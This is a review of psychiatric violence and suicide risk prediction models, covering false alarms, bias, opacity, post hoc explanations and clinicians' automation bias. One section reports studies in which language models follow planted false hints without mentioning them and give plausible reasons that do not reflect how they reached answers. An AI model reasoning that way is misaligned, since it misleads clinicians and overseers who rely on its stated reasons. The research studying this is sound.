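People have argued or feared that predicting aggression can help cause it, but these ward studies have not measured whether it does. Lindkvist, Håkansson and Garpenhag (2026), in *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, interviewed two developers and four staff members about a new checklist in two Swedish emergency units. Staff liked asking the same questions about every patient because it kept anyone from judging a person by how frightening he looked. But they worried that a single high rating might follow someone for years, that colleagues would use force sooner, and that wary staff might provoke the behaviour they expected. One interviewee said that staff sometimes rated unfamiliar patients as high-risk to be safe. Another thought that such mistakes mattered little because nobody would mistreat the patient. Six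 interviews can show that these concerns exist, but not how often the feared harms occur.

Florisse and Delespaul's results are slight evidence against a strong loop, since staff did not rate patients as significantly more aggressive after daily scoring began. A proper test would hide the scores of a random half of patients from staff and have observers who did not know the scores count outbursts. If flagged patients whose scores were shown had more incident reports than those whose scores were hidden, but no more outbursts, the flag would be changing what staff record. If they also had more outbursts, it would be changing how patients behave.

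### Who gets the false alarms?

Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined which patients nurses at the Toronto hospital wrongly expected to become violent. They used records of 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients between 2016 and 2022. All the patients had come through the emergency department, and nurses had used the DASA to rate their risk over the next 24 hours.

Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024) reports that the ratings matched what happened in 76% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the matches were low ratings for patients who had no violent incident. In Moscovici and colleagues' overlapping data from the same hospital, 83% of patients had no violent incident within 60 days. Rating everyone as low-risk would therefore have been correct for about 83% of patients, but would have identified none of those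 who became violent.

Before adjustment, false alarms (high ratings not followed by violence) were more likely for men than for women, and for Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients. When Dharma and colleagues adjusted each factor for all the others, the associations with race and gender weakened or lost statistical significance, but others remained. Patients who arrived with the police were 2.14 times as likely to have a false alarm as those who admitted themselves (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). False alarms were also more likely for people in supportive or unstable housing, and about three times as likely for patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders as for those with depression or anxiety.

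The adjusted result doesn't prove that race doesn't matter. Suppose nurses wrongly rate 30% of police arrivals as high-risk and 14% of everyone else, whatever their race. If police bring in half of the Black patients and a fifth of the white ones, 22% of Black patients and about 17% of white patients will be false alarms. Adjusting for police arrival removes this gap, because nurses treat Black and white patients who arrived the same way alike, but Black patients still get more false alarms overall. The unadjusted figure is therefore needed to measure the burden on each group, even though the adjusted figure helps to locate the cause.

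The police figure does not prove that nurses misjudge these patients, either. If people who arrive with the police really are violent more often, even a well-calibrated scale will produce more false alarms among them, as the discussion of fairness explains. Nurses may also have prevented some incidents. Still, a police escort partly reflects who called for help and which services were available that night. Dharma and colleagues are concerned that clinicians treat it as a sign of danger, and a model trained on the hospital's records could easily learn the same association.

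### A model that reads the nurses' notes

*Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Dutch attempt to automate the judgment. It used notes that psychiatrists and nurses wrote from four weeks before admission until the end of the first day. Software turned the text into numbers that reflect words and their context, and a classifier used them to separate admissions with a violent or threatening incident in the rest of the first four weeks from those without one. The labels came from forms that staff involved in the incidents had to fill in.

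The researchers built one model at a university hospital in Utrecht and another at a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area, each with about 3,200 admissions. They then applied each model at the other hospital.

| Trained in | Tested in | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 33% | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 34% | 34% |
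| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.722 | 25% | 25% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.643 | 13% | 13% |

When each model was tested at the site where it was developed, about one in three of its flags was correct. That is a far higher share than in suicide prediction because aggression is more common, with an incident within four weeks in 8% to 9% of admissions. Each model still missed two-thirds of the admissions with an incident. Performance fell when the models were swapped between sites, which suggests that they had partly learned patterns specific to the local patients and to how local staff wrote their notes.

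A separate analysis of single words gives some idea of those habits. "Aggressive" and "angry" were associated with later violence, as expected, but so were "emergency medication", "seclusion room", "staff" and a legal term that the study translates as "arrest". Like "therapist" in the childhood anxiety model, these four terms describe how other people had already responded to the patient.

In 2022, another Dutch psychiatric hospital tried a similar algorithm in two acute clinics. According to *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise* (Egher, Carboni and Wehrens, 2025), the hospital trained it on notes and incident reports from 2017 to 2019. The algorithm searched current notes for words associated with incidents and gave each patient a daily score between 0 and 1. In one clinic, only the psychiatrist and the coordinator received the scores, because the hospital wanted to avoid a "self-fulfilling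 prophecy". In the other, all staff received a spreadsheet ranking patients from highest to lowest risk.

Chiara Carboni observed the pilot from July to October. The nurses did not object at first, since the hospital hoped that the algorithm would eventually replace checklists they found burdensome. Some tried to guess how their own notes had affected a score. But the nurses judged aggression differently from the algorithm. They wanted to know why a patient had raised their voice before they acted, because it might be a threat from one patient and a sign of low blood sugar in another.

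*Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute as a conflict between doubt and pre-emption. Nurses looked for innocent explanations of a patient's behaviour to avoid punishing the patient needlessly. Because they filled in the Brøset score themselves, they could factor in that doubt. The algorithm was meant to identify potentially aggressive patients before any warning signs appeared. Nurses thought acting on its scores would be punitive, and they refused to do it. They also kept the scores out of handovers and treatment discussions.

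This is good evidence of why experienced staff might reject a score, but it can't show that the scores would have harmed patients, because nurses hardly used them. For the same reason, comparing the two clinics would reveal little about a feedback loop. Carboni and colleagues go further and argue that professionals can hardly make pre-emptive decisions without also adopting punitive attitudes. That seems too strong, because a nurse could respond to an early flag by sitting down with the patient or arranging a visit from a relative. The Finnish files show that staff sometimes choose such measures but use medication and seclusion more often.

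The Toronto findings complicate the defence of nurses' judgment. The Dutch nurses gave patients the benefit of the doubt, but if nurses elsewhere are less willing to do so for someone who arrives with the police, their discretion leads to unequal treatment. A model could make that pattern easier to see, or it could reproduce the pattern and make it look objective.

### How strong is the case for PRIME?

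The most ambitious recent model is PRIME (Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events), from the Waypoint Centre, a psychiatric hospital in Ontario with forensic and ordinary wards. Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues trained it on records from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 900 patients from 2024 (*Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, 2026). PRIME is a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's last seven days in sequence. It uses 40 variables, such as sleep, meals, medication, diagnosis and earlier incidents, to predict whether staff will log an adverse event in the next 24 hours. Those events include self-harm and suicide attempts as well as aggression.

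Supporters of prediction argue that existing scales identify risk too late. They say a model that continuously analyses patient records could warn staff while there is still time to talk to the patient, without adding paperwork. PRIME, one such model, had an AUC of 0.83 in its main test. In a direct comparison, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the DASA, an existing scale.

The comparison favours PRIME because the researchers tested the DASA, which nurses use to predict aggression, against the whole range of events, including self-harm. They also reduced its eight possible scores to two categories, which discards information. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge the difference in outcomes and suggest it probably explains the DASA's low result. In Toronto, where the outcome was violence, the DASA reached 0.73. A fairer test would compare both tools on aggression alone and keep the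 full DASA scale.

PRIME also caught only 30% of the events at the threshold the researchers used. Among patients with no incidents in the training data, its AUC was 0.62, only a little better than chance, while the DASA's was 0.50, which is chance level. An early warning would be most useful for these patients, because staff have the least reason to worry about them.

The model's predicted risks closely matched the observed rates. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.036, where 0 is perfect. But events were rare (2,106 in 48,313 encounters), so assigning every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.042, only slightly worse.

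PRIME missed a larger share of events among Black patients than among white patients, whereas the usual fear is overprediction. It identified 16% of events for Black patients, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 38% and 0.84 for white patients. The test data included only 73 Black patients, so these figures are uncertain. Low sensitivity might spare some Black patients unnecessary restraint, but it would also deny them early help before a suicide attempt. PRIME combines self-harm and aggression in one score, although the two call for different responses. A hospital can't decide whether missed events or false alarms are worse without knowing which of the two the score predicts for a patient.

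PRIME's design could also produce a small feedback loop. During training, the model receives the true record of the previous day's events, but in use it receives its own prediction for that day. A false alarm on Monday could therefore raise Tuesday's score even if nobody on the ward reacted to it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested PRIME only on past records and say a live pilot is the next step. An evidence summary from Waypoint Centre (2026) notes that few studies have examined such tools in real use. The evidence across the wider field is weaker still. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2026), a systematic review, judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, found that only three had tested a model on outside data, and concluded that current models have poor clinical utility. A later model could still be useful, but a hospital that wants one should measure coercion as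 well as violence. A Finnish study of an electronic DASA, listed on the trial website Syfrah, is designed to measure both.

### Auditing the hospital instead of the patient

The Toronto researchers have also proposed using these models to look for bias in the system that produced the data. Their protocol, *Predictive care* (2023), notes that many patients identified as being at risk never become violent, and that no study had examined which groups were over-represented among a model's false positives. According to AMS, a Canadian health care charity, a team led by the anthropologist Laura Sikstrom, a co-author of the study of nurses' ratings, designed a prototype "Fairness Dashboard" with clinicians, data scientists and people who have had mental health disorders. The dashboard uses information that the hospital's patients have reported since 2016 about their background and circumstances.

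An audit of this kind can be useful even if no clinician sees a patient's score. If false alarms cluster among people who arrive with the police, the hospital can change what nurses hear at handover, review its decisions to restrain these patients, or work with the city on crisis teams that don't involve officers. The model's mistakes then lead to scrutiny of the hospital without restricting any patient's freedom.

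The audit still depends on the incident reports, so it would miss any bias in what staff choose to write up. To detect that bias, the hospital would need an independent account of events on the ward from trained observers or patients.

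## Why are the scores hard to check, and do explanations help?

In the 2022 Dutch ward pilot, the algorithm gave each patient a daily score, and some nurses tried to guess how their own notes had affected it. Their problem was opacity, which means that a clinician, auditor or patient cannot find out why a model gave a score. Opacity has several sources, some easier for a health system to remove than others.

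### Complexity, secrecy and missing inputs

Some models, such as random forests and neural networks, are too complex for anyone to follow. A neural network can contain millions of weights, and publishing them would not help much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, note that even the designers of such a system cannot work out why it produces each output.

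Other models are opaque because a company keeps them secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate but would be hard to make money from. A health system can avoid this problem by refusing to buy secret models. Disclosure is feasible, since anyone can read the list of 61 variables in the original suicide model used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

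Even a simple, public model is opaque to a clinician who sees the score without its inputs. Suppose a patient with a score of 5% tells her psychiatrist that she took an overdose last week. The psychiatrist doesn't know whether the score already includes the overdose, so raising the estimate might count it twice, and leaving the estimate alone might ignore the most important fact in the case. Rudin describes the same problem in court, where judges have to combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime and may not know that the score leaves this out.

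Clerical errors are also hard to spot when a score's inputs are hidden. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff got 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake. Showing the inputs beside the score would let clinicians and patients find some of these errors.

A formula can also be opaque to people without the training to read it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) includes this in a classification of opacity taken from Jenna Burrell. For example, a patient may not understand a regression that describes them, even if a statistician can follow it easily.

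### Why checking is harder in psychiatry

A doctor who doubts a model's reading of a scan can often order a biopsy, but psychiatrists have few laboratory tests or scans that can confirm a diagnosis. In *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026) argue that because diagnosis rests on what patients report, clinicians have no objective standard against which to check an opaque result. They conclude that psychiatry should prefer readable models whenever they perform comparably to opaque ones.

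Their argument is strongest for diagnosis. It is weaker for suicide prediction because a suicide is a definite event, even if officials sometimes misclassify it, so a developer can compare predicted with recorded deaths across thousands of patients. But a clinician cannot check a single patient's score this way. If a model correctly estimates somebody's risk of attempting suicide at 5%, that person will most likely not attempt it, so the clinician cannot tell from three uneventful months whether the score was right.

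Successful care also makes the scores harder to check, because a prevented suicide attempt looks the same in the records as a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 50 would attempt suicide without extra help, and staff prevent 20 of the attempts. The records show 30 attempts, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 3% instead of 5%. The records would look the same if only 30 patients had been in danger and the extra help had prevented no attempts.

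To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a comparison group of patients whose clinicians do not receive the flags. Doukas and colleagues recommend such groups, with ethical safeguards. The safeguards matter because the researchers would be withholding a warning that might save a life.

### A model that a clinician can read

A model is readable if a person can follow its calculation from start to finish. The simplest kind is a short weighted sum. Here is an invented model applied to an invented patient, a 42-year-old woman who recently left hospital.

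| Item in the record | Weight | Does it apply? | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, the same for everyone | −5.0 | Yes | −5.0 |
| Suicide attempt in the past year | 1.4 | Yes | 1.4 |
| Discharge from a psychiatric ward in the past 90 days | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.8 | No | 0 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |

The sum is −2.1, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts to a risk of 10.9%. Her psychiatrist can check each line. If he finds that the attempt happened three years ago and a clinic re-entered the code at a recent visit, he can subtract 1.4, which lowers the sum to −3.5 and the risk to 2.9%. He can also see that the model doesn't include her brother's death last month, so he has to account for it himself.

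A regression gets harder to understand as it includes more variables. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The regression for suicide attempts in the seven American health systems kept 94 variables. A computer can list the variables that contributed most to a patient's score, but nobody can keep the whole formula in mind.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

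When a model is too complex for people to follow, developers often use a second method to explain each score after the model produces it. This is called a post hoc explanation. Two common methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the childhood anxiety team used to find influential words in clinical notes, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both can work without examining the model's internal workings, by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes.

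Suppose a complex model estimates a patient's risk at 2% with neither a recent discharge nor missed appointments, 4% with only the discharge, 3% with only the missed appointments, and 11% with both. A patient with both wants to know why she scored 11%.

LIME makes altered copies of her record by switching items off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. In this example, her own record has a weight of 1, copies with one change have a weight of 1/2, and the copy with two changes has a weight of 1/4. LIME then fits a short weighted sum of the items to the model's scores and reports each item's coefficient as its importance. The discharge gets 6 percentage points and the missed appointments get 5.

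SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the average score over many patients. For simpler arithmetic, the baseline here is 2%, the score for a patient with neither item. SHAP adds the patient's items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each item makes. If the discharge comes first, it raises the score by 2 points, from 2% to 4%. If it comes second, it raises the score by 8 points, from 3% to 11%. Its average contribution is therefore 5 points. The same calculation gives 4 points for the missed appointments. Together, the contributions add up to 9 points, the difference between 2% and 11%. With 40 inputs there would be about a trillion combinations, so software normally has to use shortcuts or estimate the averages from a sample.

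| Patient's record | Score from the complex model | Score from LIME's short sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 2% | −0.7% |
| Discharge only | 4% | 5.3% |
| Missed appointments only | 3% | 4.3% |
| Both | 11% | 10.3% |

LIME's sum is close to the true score for this patient but gives somebody with neither item a negative risk, which is impossible. The two methods also give different figures for the same patient and model. More importantly, a reader can't tell from either list that most of the risk comes from the combination. If the record showed no missed appointments, the score would fall by 7 points, from 11% to 4%, rather than by the 5 or 4 points a reader would expect from the explanations.

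Changing items in a real record separately can also produce an impossible patient, such as someone who has left a psychiatric ward without ever being admitted. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that people can deliberately fool SHAP, and they relay advice to keep unrealistic records out of its calculations.

### Why a listed factor is not a target for treatment

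An importance figure describes how an input affects the score, but a doctor can't use it to predict what would happen if the patient's circumstances changed. For example, the veterans' model uses a statin prescription as a predictor. Stopping a statin might change a veteran's score, but nobody should expect it to change his risk of suicide.

An input can lower a patient's risk score even when it is a reason to treat the patient more urgently. One well-known model for predicting death from pneumonia gave people with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which made them more likely to survive. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low scores would have put them in danger.

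Cinà and colleagues favour explanations but accept that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. Readable models have the same limitation. The weight of 0.9 for a recent discharge in the invented example does not mean that a longer hospital stay would have made the patient safer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar patients who stayed for different lengths of time, ideally in a randomised trial.

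A post hoc explanation can also name an input that the model never used. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. She argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. The result could still be unfair to Black defendants, but the remedy would be different.

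### What clinicians wanted from a Dutch suicide model

GGzE, a Dutch mental health institution that treats about 17,000 patients a year around Eindhoven, met many of these problems while building a model to predict suicide risk. In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026) followed the developers, who used the records of 5,044 patients to predict suicides and suicide attempts within a month among inpatients with severe mental illness.

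The developers chose extreme gradient boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. This improved accuracy but made the model too complex to interpret directly. Clinicians told the developers that accuracy was not enough. They also wanted to know why a patient's risk was high so that they could trust the result, account for their decisions and plan treatment. In response, the developers planned a dashboard of explanations.

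Such a dashboard can meet only part of that request. It can help a clinician notice a wrong entry, but it can't identify which change in treatment would reduce the danger. The input names could also mislead clinicians. The records contained no direct measure of the quality of the therapeutic relationship, so the team instead used the number of primary practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay. A clinician who saw "therapeutic relationship" on the dashboard might try to repair a relationship that was already good.

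Clinicians valued a suicide prevention questionnaire more than any other input. The institution's rules required one for every patient at least once a year, but the developers found a recent one in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that staff often completed it only when they were already worried. A model that relied on the answers would therefore have been built mostly around patients whom staff already considered high-risk, and might have worked worse for everyone else. Patients under 18 were less likely than older patients to have a questionnaire, although their rates of suicidal incidents were similar. The developers used other information from the records instead of the questionnaire.

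Some people at the institution then proposed letting the algorithm choose which patients got the questionnaire, to save time. The medical director and other clinical experts refused. They preferred an alert prompting staff to complete a missing questionnaire if the tone of a patient's daily notes became more negative. The alert seems a sensible use of an opaque model, because a false alarm leads to a conversation and the patient's answers give the clinician something to check.

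The institution had not yet used the algorithm in care, and Hummel and colleagues learned the clinicians' views mainly through the developers. Their study is qualitative, so it does not establish how much less accurate a simpler model would have been.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

*Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) used two waves of a national survey, a year apart, to predict which veterans would report suicidal thoughts in the past year. The simplest model added up the answers to the PHQ-2, two questions about low mood and loss of interest. The researchers compared it with five methods, from logistic regression to a neural network, each using either 9 or 32 predictors.

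| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of two answers | 0.80 |
| Five methods with 9 predictors | 0.78–0.83 |
| Five methods with 32 predictors | 0.85–0.88 |

The best model scored 0.08 higher than the two questions, so it ranked about 8 more pairs in every 100 correctly. At least 0.05 of that gain came from the extra predictors, because even the weakest method with 32 predictors reached 0.85. Using regression instead of the best method, with the same 32 predictors, would have lowered the score by at most 0.03. Collecting more information and using a complex method are therefore separate decisions, and in this study the extra information improved the ranking more.

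The researchers called the improvement over the two questions clinically modest. The study is a limited guide to suicide prediction because it predicted suicidal thoughts, not attempts, and questions about depression are closely related to those thoughts. But its result fits the evidence from health records. The veterans' department cut its model from 381 variables to 61 with little loss in performance, and complex methods did not outperform regression in the seven American health systems.

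Rudin argues that interpreting a model can make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, but interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions. Psychiatric records also contain many errors.

Using a readable model probably sacrifices more accuracy when the data include free text. In the study of children's emergency visits, adding a language model's analysis of the notes and other data from the file greatly improved the detection of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A short formula can't process clinical notes directly. One compromise would be to have a language model extract dated facts from the notes, which staff could check, and then combine those facts in a short formula.

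### Should hospitals insist on readable models?

Rudin believes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need that model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the clinician cannot tell which.

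The philosopher Alex John London rejects a general requirement that people be able to understand how a model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory false. London argues that a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may miss patients the more accurate model would have found. He would judge a model by its accuracy in tests and allow its use only for the decision researchers tested it on.

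London wants models tested against usual care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, so the comparison with lithium would justify using an opaque model that had passed such a trial but gives little support to an untested one. None of the suicide models described so far has passed one. The evaluation of the veterans' programme could not establish whether it prevented deaths, even with tens of thousands of flagged patients. The comparison is also weaker because a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas the Dutch violence models lost accuracy when researchers swapped them between two sites.

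Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, agree with much of Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behaviour over many patients. With a single patient, the clinician has to judge whether the explanation makes sense, often by intuition alone. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, which suggests that intuition is a poor test.

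Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies more to images than to records. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch of a scan what the model detected there, but knows what a blood glucose value means. This distinction holds for laboratory values but is weaker in psychiatry, where "agitated" may record a nurse's impression and "therapeutic relationship" may be a count of practitioners.

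Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on practical grounds. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and other people still find those reasons useful. In one study, radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced its result. Radiologists can examine the highlighted area themselves, but a psychiatrist cannot check a predicted suicide attempt this way. Experiments on whether explanations reduce overreliance have had mixed results.

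Rudin's argument is stronger for models built on coded records. The loss of accuracy seems small, and a clinician who can check a score line by line may catch an error that an average accuracy figure would not reveal. Readable formulas still need testing because they can be wrong. Post hoc explanations are more useful to developers, who can use them to discover, for example, that a model relies on the word "therapist".

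### Do a language model's reasons match its predictions?

Large language models seem to offer a way around the dispute because they can read a patient's notes and write reasons for their conclusions. Those reasons help a clinician check a prediction only if they reflect how the model produced it, a property researchers call faithfulness.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. They asked each model for an answer and its reasoning, then deleted from the question the information that one step of the reasoning relied on, and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers also added false hints, such as a statement that option B was correct. The models chose the wrong option suggested by the hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint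 in their reasoning, and the third mentioned it about half the time. A mistaken diagnosis in a psychiatric patient's referral letter might have the same effect.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, some of them small or old. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. For symptoms, which psychiatry depends on most, the figure was 19.2%. Across all concepts, removal changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers attribute this difference to shortcuts that the models later justified with plausible reasons.

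Some of these results could occur even if the explanations were faithful. A careful psychiatrist could cite five clear signs of depression and still make the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing. Removing one clue at a time therefore underestimates how many clues mattered, especially in easy cases. The failure to mention hints is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because those hints demonstrably changed the answers.

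Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that avoids this problem. If a model's stated reasons are faithful, they should help an observer predict how it will answer a slightly different question. The researchers asked 18 models about subjects such as heart disease and diabetes, then had other language models predict their answers for similar cases, with and without the explanations. They calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

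gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some real information about the model. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

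Explanations can help people too, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Models do worse when asked what would have changed their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to propose either much larger changes than necessary or small changes that would not have worked. Clinicians should therefore not rely on a language model to tell them which improvement would have taken a patient off the high-risk list.

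None of these experiments involved predicting suicide or violence, and companies have since released newer models. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that had compared a model's stated reasons with its internal calculations.

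A mental health model can also be right when the conversation doesn't support its answer. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined interviews with 343 people, each scored for eight symptoms of depression. In 82.8% of the 2,744 combinations of person and symptom, the transcript did not contain enough evidence to support a judgment. But if most people in such a dataset sleep normally, a model can answer "no sleep problem" and usually be correct, even if nobody mentioned sleep.

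The researchers tested three language models on 87 of these combinations, asking in four ways. Depending on the model and the method, between 69% and 97% of the correct answers lacked sufficient evidence in the interview. These figures depend heavily on the data. In a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, 74% of the judgments had enough evidence, compared with 2% in a set of English ones. Other language models decided what counted as sufficient evidence, although a check by human reviewers supported the main finding.

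One of the four methods required the model to quote a decisive statement by the patient. A clinician can find the quotation in the transcript and notice, for instance, that the patient was talking about her mother's insomnia. However, the quotation doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

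## Do clinicians rely too much on the scores, or ignore them?

In experiments, wrong advice from a model makes clinicians less accurate, and explanations of the advice have not reliably prevented this. In everyday care, clinicians may more often ignore the scores. When a Tennessee hospital displayed a suicide warning as an icon in the patient's file, clinicians chose to assess the patient at only 4% of the flagged visits.

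### Following a wrong score, or trusting a silent one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to assume no action is needed when it gives none, despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission, according to van Zyl (2026) in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

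Suppose a model flags a man as high-risk because a clinic re-entered the code for an old overdose. He is sleeping well and is back at work, and his wife confirms this. A psychiatrist who keeps him in hospital because of the flag makes an error of commission. Now suppose a woman tells a nurse that she has been saving up tablets. If the nurse sees no alert and so doesn't ask about suicide, the nurse makes an error of omission.

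Errors of omission could matter a great deal in suicide prevention because most people in danger score below the threshold, as they did in the American veterans' programme.

Clinicians are sometimes right to follow a score. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a psychiatrist working alone would be right in 70. If she always follows the model, she gets 80 right. If she overrules it on a hunch in 20 cases, and the model was right in 15 of them, she gets 70 right. But if she overrules it only in 10 cases where she knows something the record omits, and the model was wrong in 8 of them, she gets 86 right. Relying on a model is therefore justified when it has proved more accurate than the clinician for similar patients and the clinician has no important information that the model lacks.

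### Antidepressant advice that was wrong a third of the time

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, responded to advice about antidepressants. Each clinician worked through 17 online scenarios based on five invented patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice, and the other 12 included a recommended drug and several alternatives. The researchers chose the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of a machine-learning model. They made a third of the recommendations wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

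Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0). Participants received the points for the drug they chose.

| Advice shown | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong (all types of explanation combined) | 0.299 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with a statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
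| Wrong, with four items from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with prescribing rules written by experts | 0.327 |

Incorrect advice lowered scores significantly, while the small gain from correct advice could be due to chance. Correct advice was twice as common, so the gain and the loss cancelled out, and clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it.

The participants therefore relied on the advice both too much and too little. The simulated system would have scored 0.667, so a clinician who always followed it would have scored nearly twice the participants' average. The researchers set that accuracy, so it doesn't show that any real model chooses antidepressants this well. The participants also didn't sense when they were going wrong. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 3.67 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice.

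Participants scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of items from the patient's history, the kind of explanation that LIME and SHAP produce. They scored significantly lower than they did without advice, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that such a list makes bad advice more persuasive, and it also gives no good reason to expect the list to protect against bad advice.

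Some participants may have answered carelessly, which casts some doubt on the data. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. Those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy, yet with higher ratings of the advice's usefulness.

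### Would a clinician notice that a model is biased?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without a model, then three with a standard model and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

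The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model | No explanation | With explanation |
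|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point worsening to a 7.2-point improvement. Explanations may help modestly, but clinicians would still do worse than with no model.

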